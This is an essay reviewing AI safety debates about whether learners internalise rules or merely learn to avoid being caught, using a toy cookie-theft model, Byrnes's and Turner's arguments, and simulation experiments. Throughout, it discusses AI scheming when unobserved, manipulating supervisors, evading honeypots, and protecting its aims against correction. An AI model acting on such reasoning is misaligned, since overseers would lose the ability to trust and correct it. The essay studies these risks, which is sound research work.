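Both sides of the cookie dispute fit this model. Alexander's story works without a guilt term if the boy doesn't revise his rule when his $p$ falls. Yudkowsky's built-in machinery for dealing with theft could include the guilt term $g$. Both accounts predict the same behaviour while the child is too clumsy to get away with theft, so a five-year-old who has stopped taking cookies is no evidence for either. They differ over people who know they could get away with it.

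The bottom row of the table also shows why harsher punishment wouldn't satisfy Byrnes. If the parents raised the punishment to −40, stealing would be worthwhile only when $p$ was below 0.025, and very few children are that good at avoiding being caught. But when $p$ is zero, theft without guilt is worth +1 whatever the punishment.

### What happens if every theft is caught

So far we have used the model to work out which actions would benefit the child. The actions she learns may differ from these, depending on which thefts she has experienced.

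Suppose she judges a planned theft by adding up two learned values, $w_{\text{steal}}$ for taking the cookie and $w_{\text{caught}}$ for getting caught. A theft that her parents catch brings 1 − 4 = −3 in total. If they catch every theft, her experience fixes only the sum:

$$w_{\text{steal}} + w_{\text{caught}} = -3$$

She might put −3 on stealing and nothing on getting caught, in which case she has internalised a rule against stealing. Or she could put +1 on stealing and −4 on getting caught, in which case she has learned a rule against being caught. Both pairs add up to −3, so both fit every scolding she has had. A very simple learner that starts with both values at zero and splits each correction equally between them ends up with −1.5 for each. In an empty house, it would still expect stealing to be unpleasant and would leave the cookies alone.

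A single unnoticed theft breaks the tie, because it brings +1 and no punishment. With enough such thefts among the punished ones, the two values settle at +1 and −4. This is a simple version of Byrnes's argument, which depends heavily on the premise that the learner will sometimes steal without being punished.

### The learner that never tries

The learned rule can last for years if the learner seldom tries stealing again. Suppose the simple learner, with its value of −1.5 for stealing, moves that value a tenth of the way towards each new result. It would need nine unnoticed thefts in a row before stealing looked attractive. If it had one safe opportunity a day and experimented on one in a hundred, that would take about two and a half years. If it never experimented, it would keep the rule for good, and Alexander's cookie thief could stay honest in this way.

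A learner can also avoid experiments on purpose, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug. Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Somebody who didn't want to become a thief could likewise stay away from easy thefts.

Byrnes gives two reasons to doubt that this will keep an AI honest. One is that by the time the AI is clever enough to avoid the experiments, it has already done them. It learned the rules by breaking them, and some of the violations went unpunished. He also argues that minor dishonesty can gradually become serious, as when flattering a supervisor turns into manipulating them, or leaving out a borderline detail turns into covering one's tracks. He originally gave this progression more prominence, but toned it down after criticism from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, and now accepts that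 AI assistants might keep it from going very far.

His other answer is that a planner doesn't need practice. Shah had pointed out that training rewards an AI for what it did over some limited period, so a plot that succeeds only after that period would never be rewarded. Byrnes replied that people aren't restricted in this way. His ten-year-old son is pursuing a 30-year career plan, though he can't have been rewarded for its later stages. By the same reasoning, a child who has never taken a cookie can work out that the kitchen is empty and that cookies taste good.

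This second answer is stronger, but it doesn't settle which rule the child has learned. Predicting that nobody will notice a theft makes it attractive only if she has learned to dislike getting caught rather than stealing itself. The simple learner with −1.5 on each value could predict that nobody would notice and still not want the cookie. Foresight helps a learner exploit a rule against being caught, but it doesn't by itself turn an aversion to stealing into an aversion to being caught.

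Another commenter on *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* suggested building caution into the learner. The learner would track its uncertainty about the value of each option and assume something near the worst about anything it hadn't tested. The commenter thinks that people and most other vertebrates already do this by instinct. Byrnes had considered a cruder version, a flat penalty for unfamiliar situations, and rejected it because it would also stop the AI from having new ideas. The commenter's version avoids this problem by letting the learner reduce its uncertainty through careful investigation. But the learner would investigate stealing by committing small thefts under safe conditions.

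### The learner that protects its aims

A learner might also protect a good rule because it cares about the rule. Byrnes imagines a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is years into a successful disarmament project. He refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, because after taking it he would no longer finish the project. AI researchers expect capable agents to resist changes to their aims for this reason, whatever those aims are.

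A machine that had learned to care about not stealing might then try to keep later experience from changing that concern. Defenders of shard theory, who think that early rewards build up a collection of values in a learner, rely on something like this. Byrnes accepts that the effect is real and important, but regards it as a strong tendency with exceptions. People are wary of brainwashing, and some radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative. Yet plenty of adults are glad that their desires have changed over the years, and call it growing wiser.

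A machine can also protect bad aims just as well as good ones. If it had learned a rule against being caught, it would have the same reason to stop people from correcting it. It locks in whatever aims it has when it becomes able to protect them, and Byrnes notes that these may depend on accidents of training, even on the random numbers the program starts with.

That would make the timing of an upbringing very important. If guardians catch nearly every violation while a learner is still naive, it might have an honest rule worth protecting by the time it can plan ahead. Getting away with a few early violations might prevent that, and Byrnes expects the learner to get away with some first. But he hasn't measured how many unnoticed violations it takes to spoil an honest rule, and the number would depend on how a particular machine learns.

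### Honesty that usually pays

For most people in most situations, honesty also brings the most reward. A learner might therefore keep an honest rule even though it doesn't quite match what earns the reward, much as people keep checking their phones when there is usually nothing new.

Suppose a child has a hundred chances to steal. In 95 of them $p$ is 0.6, and in the other five it is 0 because nobody could find out. If she can't tell the two kinds apart, she has to go by the average $p$ of 0.57. Stealing then loses her an average of 1.28 cookies per theft, so she does best never to steal. Once she can recognise the five safe chances, she does best to steal only then, gaining one cookie each time.

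Byrnes warns in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this kind of learner may stop cooperating where cooperation doesn't benefit it, even if it usually does. The calculation supports his warning when the learner is good at telling situations apart, and the more hopeful view when it is poor at this. That creates a trade-off for anybody raising a machine, because a machine that understands people better is usually more useful but also better at recognising when they aren't looking.

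The parents could try to fix this by setting traps, such as leaving cookies out, pretending to go shopping and watching through a camera. AI researchers call such traps honeypots and use them to make seemingly safe chances to misbehave risky. Byrnes recommends them as a check, but doesn't believe they would change what the AI wants. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has tried to escape a few times and been caught and harshly punished each time. If a riot then left the guards dead and the front door open, with a bus waiting to take the prisoners to a country that wouldn't send them back, nobody would expect him to stay in his cell because he had learned to dislike escaping.

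Byrnes explains the mistake with scones. When he buys a bad scone, he concludes that this particular scone was bad. He still wants good scones, but he inspects the next one more closely. An AI that falls for a honeypot would similarly learn to inspect its opportunities more closely.

The prisoner shows that punishment doesn't always remove the desire to do the punished thing. He presumably has ordinary social instincts, yet they haven't made him internalise the rule against escaping. So if children internalise the rule against stealing, the reason can't just be that humans internalise every rule they are punished for breaking. It may matter who does the punishing, or whether the child can see that the act hurts somebody. A theory of social instincts has to explain why people internalise some of these rules and not others, which Byrnes's prison example isn't meant to do.

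Shah had a different objection to the claim that no supervision is perfect. He argued that supervisors, including AI assistants that help watch the learner, only need to be good enough that the learner can't *systematically* exploit their mistakes. He accused Byrnes of assuming that the hostile AI has flawless abilities while every helpful AI has weaknesses.

In the cookie model, Shah is right about behaviour. If the chance of being caught, $p$, stays above 0.25 in every kind of situation that the child can recognise, the child never gains by stealing, even if the parents miss almost three thefts in four. Byrnes replied that he was making a narrower claim, about what the AI would love to do if it were sure of getting away with it. In the model, $p$ is then zero, and a child who feels no guilt gains by stealing. The supervision Shah describes could be enough to run a household safely, but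 a robot's good behaviour under it wouldn't show that the robot had acquired its owners' values.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

In the model, the guilt term keeps the child honest when $p$ is zero. Nobody else sees an undetected theft, so the guilt has to come from something in the child, such as her knowledge that the car belongs to somebody else. Byrnes uses "non-behaviourist" for rewards that depend partly on such thoughts, and he believes human social rewards are of this kind.

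He illustrates the difference in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* with a supernatural being called Omega, who offers him a button each day. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien whom nobody on Earth could ever meet and spare 100,000 people HIV, so he would press it. Each offer is worse than the last, and by the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse that offer even though nobody would ever know if he accepted.

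He argues that an AI with a behaviourist reward would go all the way down this path, because each successful violation would make the next one more attractive. He himself stops because the thought of the aliens' suffering is immediately unpleasant, as real to him as stubbing a toe. In the model, his $g$ is large and his $p$ is zero.

A reader doubted that this describes people in general. They guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing, and thought that the police and everyone's dependence on other people explain more of our good behaviour than social instincts do. They pointed to colonial rule in Africa, where states answered to no higher power. Byrnes largely agreed, and said that he uses human kindness as proof that such a mind is possible and makes no claim about how common it is. This matters if we take children as the standard, because many adults who we think have internalised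 a rule may never have had a safe chance to break it.

Byrnes (2025) uses a simpler example in *Reward Function Design* to explain why guilt must be part of the reward, rather than the child simply learning to dislike stealing. A big spider is dangerous both in plain view and when it has just gone behind the sofa, but the genome can directly build a detector only for the visible one. If only the visible spider brought a negative reward, people would at first be uneasy about the hidden one too, because the two situations are similar. But no negative reward would reinforce that unease, so they would gradually learn that hidden spiders are fine. They could even make themselves feel better by shutting their eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this by learning to produce the actual negative reward at the mere thought of a nearby spider.

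Stealing works the same way in the model. A merely learned dislike of −1.5 fades with each unnoticed theft and is gone after nine. If every theft also brings guilt of 1.2, each unnoticed one is worth −0.2 in total, so the learned dislike shrinks towards −0.2 but never turns into a liking.

### Could the learner cheat its own conscience?

One commenter on *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* asked whether the same argument defeats every imperfect non-behaviourist reward. If a reward depended on some inner sign of sincerity, the learner could get away with breaking rules by faking that sign. "Follow rules unless you can get away with it" would still describe this reward, but the learner would have to fool something inside itself as well as its supervisors. The commenter still thought such a reward would be better than a purely behaviourist one.

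People do seem to cheat in this way. A girl can tell herself that she is borrowing the car, or that its owner has dozens. Suppose she feels guilty about only a fraction $q$ of her thefts, so that her average gain is $1 - 4p - 1.2q$. For the skilled child with $p = 0.1$, this gain becomes positive again once $q$ drops below 0.5, so guilt no longer deters her if she can excuse more than half of her thefts.

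Byrnes partly agreed. He said his pessimistic argument also applies to at least some non-behaviourist rewards, such as curiosity. A reward for discovering new things isn't behaviourist, because it depends on what the agent already knows, but it gives the agent no reason to care about anybody. He thinks curiosity makes an AI harder to control. In his view, a trustworthy reinforcement learner needs a non-behaviourist reward, but most of the possible ones wouldn't be enough.

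Byrnes hasn't explained precisely what makes human social instincts work, a gap he called the main unsatisfying aspect of his post on scheming. He later suggested that the brain's model of other people stops updating when nobody is there, which was meant to fill part of the gap. In *Reward Function Design*, he sets out five ways of thinking about the problem and says he doesn't yet know how to combine them. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) adds that his account of human social instincts needs much more work, especially experimental data. He has therefore developed his case that ordinary rewards leave room for a rule against being caught much further than his case that social instincts prevent such a rule.

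In the textbook view, the reward is what the agent is trying to get. A comment under *Reward Function Design* suggests that an agent could instead treat its reward as evidence about what is valuable, as a thermometer reading is evidence about temperature, and allow for the evidence to be wrong. The commenter expected such an agent to be careful about doing anything irreversible.

This would change what an agent learns from an unpunished theft. If the girl took her father's scolding as evidence that stealing is bad, and knew he hadn't seen the latest theft, she would learn nothing from his silence and would keep the rule. Alexander made a similar guess, that evolution disposed people to take punishment as a moral lesson. But the agent would need to start with the idea that some things are bad apart from their consequences for itself, and ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't supply that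 idea.

### Whether a better upbringing could make up for it

Another reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that character takes years or decades to form, and that a good reward function can no more guarantee a good AI than gene editing can guarantee the next Nelson Mandela. The reader suggested that people might have to talk to AIs and teach them as they do children, before the AIs become superintelligent.

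Byrnes accepts that both the reward and the environment shape what an agent wants. He said that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela would probably have had quite different goals if he had lived his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people. Even a good reward function would need a suitable environment designed along with it. But he thinks that no environment can make up for a bad enough reward function, and that every reward function in the reinforcement learning literature so far is that bad.

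In the cookie model, parents can change how often they catch a theft and how severely they punish it, but they can't add guilt to a learner that has none. The claim that "no environment" would work is still too strong for this model, because the simple learner stays honest if its parents catch every theft in childhood and it never experiments afterwards. Byrnes doubts anyone could maintain these conditions. He expects advanced AIs to go on learning after they leave the laboratory, in a world their programmers can't control.

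## Theories on which little needs to be built in

Several people think Byrnes underrates how much a learner can pick up from suitable experience. They accept that a child must start with some rewards and a way of learning from them, but they think evolution could have supplied a few simple rewards and left the rest to learning. If so, a robot might need very little built in for a human-like upbringing to give it human values.

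### Shard theory

In 2022, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published shard theory, which holds that a person's values are a collection of shards, learned influences on decisions that become active in the right context. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile sets off a reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend the afternoon with the friend or to tell a joke. After many such afternoons, the person has a shard for friendship.

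In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that textbooks confuse what trains an agent with what the agent wants. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in the bin. At that moment the robot is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens whatever steers it towards binning rubbish. Once the robot works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because nothing has strengthened a desire for the button. To test whether an agent wants reward itself, he asks whether it would choose the reward that pizza normally brings, without the pizza, over the pizza without the reward. He thinks some people do care about reward itself, though seldom as their main motive.

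One objection is that training favours agents that get a lot of reward, so it should favour agents that want reward. Turner replies that training favours everything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If a robot gets reward only at a goal, which is the only red object around, a robot that wants red objects does as well as one that wants reward. Evolution similarly favoured animals that left many descendants, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to leave as many as possible.

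There are also proofs that certain algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. These proofs assume that the agent explores much more thoroughly than real agents do. Such an agent would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough.

According to shard theory, the effect of scolding the girl for stealing the toy car depends on what she was thinking before she took it. If she grabbed the car on impulse, the scolding weakens the impulse to grab things. If she had reasoned that her father never checks her coat pocket, the scolding might only make her less confident in the pocket as a hiding place. This would favour punishing children while they are still too young to plan a theft, much as Alexander's cookie story does.

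But thefts that nobody notices also bring rewards, which strengthen the thoughts that led to the thefts. So shard theory doesn't solve Byrnes's problem, though it gives a reason why early scoldings might matter more than later successful thefts. The friendship example also depends on a smile being rewarding. If that reward is innate, it is a social instinct, and a robot without it wouldn't develop the same shard. Shard theory explains how a learner could come to want something other than reward, but not why it would want another person's welfare.

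In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to "model-free" methods, which strengthen or weaken an agent's tendencies without planning ahead. Critics point out that people plan, at least for important decisions, and that a planner seeking the highest expected reward is much closer to aiming at reward. Turner expects his main lessons to carry over, but suspects a lot depends on how much of an agent's computation goes into searching plans.

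He has since withdrawn one of his arguments in a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He had argued that an agent could hardly learn to seek reward early on, because it wouldn't yet have the concept of reward. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though still not the default. He notes that the argument still seems to apply to people, who love their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. It would also apply to a robot that started learning from scratch in a household.

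### What the genome can't find

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner also argues that evolution faced the same problem as engineers who want to reward an AI whenever it thinks about trees. The AI's network will form some concept of a tree during training, but the engineers can't know beforehand where the concept will be or what it will look like. Turner thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, probably starts with random connections and learns concepts like "family" from experience. If so, the genome can't specify a circuit that recognises a thought about family, or about cheating on a partner, and rewards or punishes it.

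Turner doubts that such concepts end up in roughly the same place in everybody's brain, where an innate circuit could find them, because people who are blind from birth develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to the usual place for thoughts about people would miss them in a blind person, who would then lack whatever concern for others depended on that circuit.

The genome can specify circuits that respond to sensory input, since nerve cells from the eye arrive at predictable places in the brain. Turner does not object to the idea of an innate detector for cute faces that triggers a reward.

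A commenter proposed that evolution bridged the gap through what he called proxy matching. His example was imprinting, in which a crude innate preference like that of Lorenz's goslings guides a chick until it learns what its mother looks like and the learned concept takes over. He thinks empathy develops similarly, from innate detectors for facial expressions and tones of voice that help attach feelings to a learned concept of another person's sadness. Turner wasn't persuaded, because imprinting relies on things the chick can see, which were never inaccessible.

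Another commenter pointed out that animals had circuits for regulating hunger and fear long before the cortex evolved. The cortex learns partly by predicting the signals these circuits send from the body, so its concepts become tied to those signals. Just imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off the old fear response. Turner agreed that some of this probably happens, but asked how anybody knew that it happens with abstract concepts.

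His own confidence has fallen. In 2022 he put the chance that evolution had produced a way to detect such thoughts at less than 4%, then raised it to 8% and lowered it to 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, after researchers developed gradient routing, a technique for directing what a network learns into chosen parts of the network.

Turner's argument creates a difficulty for the guilt term $g$ in the cookie model, because $g$ has to respond to the child's own thoughts. Byrnes's hidden-spider example suggests a solution, in which a crying classmate takes the place of the visible spider. Turner's argument is therefore compatible with most of what a social instinct would have to be, as long as something a child can see or hear starts the process. It does make a ready-made instinct against theft very unlikely.

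It also fits an estimate in the comments on *The heritability of human values*, which criticises shard theory on the ground that genes influence people's values. The commenter guessed that our innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified code to describe, and everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

### Empathy as a mistake in learning

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that basic empathy needs no social reward. An animal can't experience every situation, so it has to estimate how good or bad a new one would be from its resemblance to old ones. An efficient brain also uses much of the same representation for "I am in pain" as for "she is in pain", since separate concepts for self and other would take about twice the storage and data. When the animal sees another in pain, it therefore evaluates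 the situation partly as if the pain were its own.

The simple learner from the cookie model can show how this works, again with invented numbers. Let $w_{\text{pain}}$ be the value it attaches to somebody being in pain, and $w_{\text{mine}}$ the extra value it attaches to the pain being its own. Its own pain brings a reward of −10, so

$$w_{\text{pain}} + w_{\text{mine}} = -10$$

If the learner splits this equally, each value is −5. Seeing a classmate hurt her knee activates only the first value, so the learner finds the sight half as bad as hurting its own knee, although nobody has rewarded it for caring.

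Millidge predicts that empathy comes in degrees and is stronger towards those who resemble us. He reports that people do empathise more with their own group and with more closely related species. He also expects some empathy in nearly all mammals, and his best example is that rats won't pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock. Psychopathy is harder for him to explain, because psychopaths seem to lack a mechanism specific to empathy. He replies that they have wider problems, including blunted emotions and difficulty learning from punishment, which suggests a general fault in how they learn what is good or bad.

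Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that a good learner would soon stop responding to other people's rewards as if they were its own. A child who loves tofu might be pleased by her first sight of feta, which looks similar, but after one bite she forms a separate opinion of it. Eating tofu is also like watching Ahmed eat tofu in some ways, but watching him doesn't fill your stomach. Byrnes allows that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing somebody else get one, but he doesn't expect the feeling to last, because the baby doesn't get a hug.

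The toy learner behaves as Byrnes says. Each time it sees someone else in pain and feels nothing itself, $w_{\text{pain}}$ moves towards zero. If it moves a tenth of the way each time, 22 such sights in a row reduce the reaction to about a tenth of its original strength. With enough experience of both kinds of pain, the values settle at 0 for others' pain and −10 for the learner's own. Unnoticed thefts weakened the rule against stealing by the same arithmetic.

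Adults still wince when they see someone punched in the stomach, and Byrnes has to explain why they haven't unlearned this. He suggests that wincing takes so little effort that false alarms hardly matter. If a flash in the corner of your eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, it is still worth tensing your stomach every time. Making major changes to your life to help somebody takes far more effort, and he doesn't think a leftover reflex could motivate it.

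When Byrnes first raised the problem under Millidge's post, Millidge answered that people often do lose empathy with experience. Where they keep it, he suggested, another mechanism in the brain detects the empathic response and supplies a real reward, which could be positive or negative depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. That would also explain why Byrnes would be pleased if a woman who had stolen his kettle burned her fingers on it, which simple spillover can't. Millidge left open whether this mechanism is innate or learned, but if it is innate, it is a social instinct. Byrnes accepts that the overlap between self and other may be an ingredient in such instincts. Spillover is therefore a plausible starting point for the evolution of empathy, but a robot with nothing else would probably lose its empathy with experience.

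### The upbringing as training data

A more direct answer to the stealing question is that what a child learns depends on what she has seen and heard, and hardly at all on her innate starting point. One commenter proposed this as a "bitter lesson" for human values, in an online discussion of why people learn "don't steal" rather than "don't get caught". The phrase comes from Richard Sutton, who concluded from the history of AI that general learning methods with enough computing power eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in.

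Another participant in the discussion replied by comparing dogs and cats. In this person's experience, a dog is miserable about doing something forbidden even when its owner is in another country. A cat also learns what annoys people, but waits until they look away to do it. These are anecdotes, and a dog's misery is hard to interpret, but it is right to compare different learners that people treat in the same way.

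Scott Viteri makes a longer case for upbringing in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*. He imagines an AI with something like a human childhood, including a loving mother and playmates, and argues that its training would matter more than its hardware or learning algorithm. Accurate image-recognition networks tend to develop the same internal features, such as curve detectors, because those features work. Viteri expects values to converge for the same reason, since they also consist of concepts. He expects that octopuses would have reasonably human values by the time they could build modern AI, because they would have had to learn to cooperate on an enormous scale.

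Viteri acknowledges a gap in this argument, since a civilisation devoted to paperclips might also cooperate very well. He also expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, and thinks it may later regret having killed people in its teenage years. The octopus example therefore offers little reassurance to a family with a young robot.

In the comments, Byrnes gave the example of a rock raised in a loving family. When Viteri objected that his own argument was about an AI, Byrnes described a chess program that wanders around the house until it finds a chess set, then spends the next ten years playing against itself. The program grows up in the same home as a human child but has very different experiences. Byrnes says that children play with each other because they have an innate drive to play, and that some children who lack this motivation don't learn to play well with others.

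Viteri conceded that the programmer has to build something in, but thought a little would be enough. He suggested a language model that keeps notes on its own state, acts, and learns by predicting what it will observe next. Byrnes objected that such a learner could make its observations most predictable by breaking its sensors.

The chess program shows that a household provides no training data until the learner takes an interest in it, but not how much of that interest has to be innate. A slight innate preference for faces and voices might be enough to begin a fairly normal childhood, and upbringing could then supply most of the rest.

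### Learning morals from society

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, took a similar position in the comments on *Against empathy-by-default*. Where laws and customs work well, he argued, most people learn that theft and violence don't benefit them. They come to reject both on moral as well as practical grounds, which is why they don't start stealing the moment it becomes safe. In a different society, they would eventually acquire different principles. If slaughtering animals became illegal and taboo, he expects most people would end up thinking it wrong.

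Byrnes answered that people don't turn every useful habit into a moral rule. Using a bookmark is usually a good idea, but nobody condemns people who don't. When he was a child, driving a car was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him, but as soon as he was old enough he drove without hesitation. On his account, the norms can be almost anything, but the pride people take in following them is innate.

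Barnett suggested that people moralise the habits others teach them in moral terms, rather than every useful habit. He also suggested that they benefit from doing so, because a person who thinks stealing is wrong is easier to trust than one who merely finds it unprofitable. This explains why societies teach morality, but not why the teaching works, since a learner with purely selfish rewards could hear that stealing is wrong and learn only that its parents disapprove.

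Perhaps caring about approval is itself learned. People who are liked get more help, food and protection, so even a selfish learner has reason to want others to like it. Another commenter on Byrnes's post added that being nice brings good results in almost every setting a person encounters, so the habit never has to change. Byrnes replied that somebody who is kind for this reason will betray you when the situation changes.

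*Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports four online experiments in which psychologists tested whether 1,500 American adults would come to value someone's happiness once it predicted money for themselves. According to USC Dornsife, the college where the psychologists work, people did begin to care more about that person, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. This counts somewhat against Byrnes's view that a learner promptly drops a feeling that no longer brings reward. But the effect was subtle, and the participants already had whatever social instincts people have, so the experiments can't show that the same training would produce concern in a learner without those instincts.

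### Where the theories disagree

The table sets out where the theories' predictions differ, with Byrnes's view in the last row.

| Theory | What it predicts that its rivals don't | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | The same rewards produce different values in learners who were thinking about different things when the rewards came | Values end up following the rewards, whatever the learner was thinking |
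| Empathy as a side effect | A learner with purely selfish rewards comes to mind others' pain, especially that of others like itself | The reaction disappears as the learner gains experience |
| Values from data | Very different learners acquire similar values from the same upbringing | Different species or machines grow up in the same home and still differ |
| Morals from society | People moralise rules that benefit them, and the morals change some time after the benefits do | People care about others in ways that no society has taught or rewarded |
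| Social instincts | A learner can be good at learning everything else and still not care about anyone | A learner with no social rewards keeps caring about others when it gains nothing by it |

Some findings fit several rows. A rat that gives up food to spare another rat a shock could be making the mistake Millidge describes or following an inherited instinct. An artificial learner would allow a cleaner test, because its designers can leave out every social reward and then see whether concern for others appears and how long it lasts. For very capable learners, though, either result could fit Millidge's theory, because he suggests that larger models may be more empathic but may also distinguish more finely between themselves and others.

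## Experiments with artificial learners

In a simulated world, a learner gets only the rewards its designers write. If it learns to help others, the designers can check whether any of those rewards already referred to other agents. The worlds in these experiments are tiny, often grids of a few squares, and the "people" in them are short programs. The experiments can show whether a particular reward is enough to produce a behavior in that setting, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen in a real household.

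### When the caregiver leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) comes closest to the cookie dispute. It examines how a learner could keep up behaviour after the caregiver who used to reward that behaviour has gone. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and one green square. It can turn on the spot without penalty, but each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. The green square has no value except that the caregiver gives the agent a reward of 0.4 for reaching it, enough to offset eight steps.

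An ordinary reinforcement learner soon learned to go to the green square. After 6,000 episodes of up to 20 steps each, the researchers removed the caregiver and let the agent keep learning. Its performance quickly dropped to zero, which was sensible because every step towards the green square was now a loss.

The researchers then gave an agent an extra neural network, which they call an internal social reward model. While the caregiver was present, this network learned to predict her rewards from the situation and the agent's action. Once she left, the agent received the predictions instead. Its total reward was

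$$U = R_e + P \cdot R_s + (1 - P) \cdot R_i$$

Here $R_e$ is the reward from the environment (only the penalty for moving), $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward and $R_i$ is the network's prediction of it. $P$ is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent. Over ten runs, agents of this kind kept reaching the green square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal rewards also helped in unfamiliar places. The researchers brought agents up on grids with one block and then moved them to grids with five, where they practised for another 6,000 episodes with only their internal rewards. These agents ended up significantly better than agents that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and about as good as agents that still received her real rewards, although ten runs could easily miss a small difference. Recognising success is easier than working out how to achieve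 it, so the network could score the agent's attempts before the agent knew the way. Similarly, a girl might recognise sharing at nursery before she is good at it.

The agent failed when its network had too little data to learn from. With a twelfth of the data, the agent collected more and more internal reward but reached the green square less and less, because it had found loops that the faulty network scored highly. In the main experiment, the network's error fell about tenfold with each doubling of the data. If that rate held throughout, a twelfth of the data would make the error thousands of times larger.

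The last experiment tested helping. A second character walked to the green square whenever it could, but a boulder blocked its path. Only the learner could move the boulder, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when the second character arrived. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the ordinary agent stopped helping, while the agent with internal rewards kept moving boulders in new layouts. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" that people get from being generous.

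But the designers built in the tendency to internalise. They state that they assume learners are "socially motivated", and the caregiver's approval counts as reward from the beginning. They also built in the switch $P$, which makes the learner treat the caregiver's absence as missing information and use its own prediction instead, whereas an ordinary learner would take the absence as evidence that the green square had become worthless. This is similar to Byrnes's suggestion that part of the brain stops learning about people when nobody is there.

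In the cookie model, the internal reward could serve as the guilt term $g$, because the learner would predict a scolding even for a theft that nobody saw. The designers only had to specify that the learner would keep a record of the caregiver's approval, and it learned what she approved of from its upbringing. That is fairly little to build in, which is encouraging for anybody who wants to raise a machine.

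However, this caregiver misses nothing while she is present. A father who is at home but overlooks some thefts would give the network examples of theft that went unscolded, and it might learn to predict which thefts he notices. The learner's conscience would then have Byrnes's problem too. The agent also never had to resist temptation, since nothing on the grid was worth more to it than the green square.

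### Taboos that other agents enforce

Other children punish too, and they often enforce rules that have no obvious point. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) simulated groups that forage for berries. One kind of berry is poisonous, but its effects are delayed, so a learner has trouble connecting the illness with the berry. Agents became better at avoiding the poisonous berry when eating it was taboo and other agents punished those who did.

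Koster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry, and the agents did better still. The researchers call this a "silly rule" and compare it to rules about hairstyles or about men wearing trousers. The agents have to learn how to enforce and comply with rules, and the silly rule gives them more practice at both, so they enforce the important rule more effectively.

Punishment can make a population of reward learners follow an arbitrary norm. An agent benefits from avoiding a harmless berry only because others would punish it for eating one. Agents that had learned only to avoid being caught could therefore keep up the custom as long as enough neighbours were watching, and an observer who saw only the custom might think that they all believed in it.

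### Company without a social reward

McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) used no social rewards in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*. They simulated a 2004 experiment in which zebrafish raised with companions of one pigment type later preferred that type, whatever their own colouring. Each of the eight virtual fish had a simulated camera and a neural network. Four orange fish grew up together in a bare white tank, and four blue fish grew up in another.

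The artificial fish were rewarded only for curiosity. Part of each fish's network predicted what the fish would see after its next movement, and the larger the error in this prediction, the more reward the fish got. After a million steps, the researchers switched off learning and put each fish between an orange shoal and a blue one. On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Five spent more than 90% of their time there and the other three between 55% and 63%, although all eight had the same design. When the researchers put all eight in one tank, each stayed closer to fish of its own colour.

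The fish were rewarded for encountering surprises, yet they came to prefer familiar companions. McGraw and colleagues explain that other fish were the least predictable things in the tank, so young fish got the most reward from following them. The habit remained after learning stopped. The researchers think learning had to stop, because a fish that kept learning would eventually find its companions predictable and look for something new. They point out that animals also have limited periods for learning, as in imprinting.

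This supports the view that evolution needed to build in very little, because a preference for one's own group, which looks like a social instinct, can come from curiosity and early experience. It is also an example of a learner getting stuck, the step in Alexander's cookie story that Byrnes doubts. But the designers decided when the fish would stop learning, and a genome would have to specify something similar.

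Liking company is also different from caring about one's companions. A curious fish would get at least as much reward from watching a companion thrash about in distress as from watching it swim. Nothing else in the tank moved, whereas a curious robot in a family home might find the television more surprising than the children.

### Seeing a need and sharing it

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, compared agents that could see another's need with agents that also counted it as their own. They started from experiments in which capuchin monkeys let a neighbour without food take some of theirs through a mesh. The simplest simulation has two agents, each with either high or low energy. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 at each step. One agent, the possessor, has the food and can either eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food,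 which restores the partner's. The partner can only wait. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

The possessor's reward comes from reducing its need, or drive, $D$:

$$r_{t+1} \propto D_t - D_{t+1}$$

The drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and about 3 when it is low, so going hungry is unpleasant and eating brings relief. The researchers tried four versions of the possessor. One knew only its own energy, and another could also see the partner's. A third couldn't see the partner's energy, but half of the partner's need counted towards its own drive:

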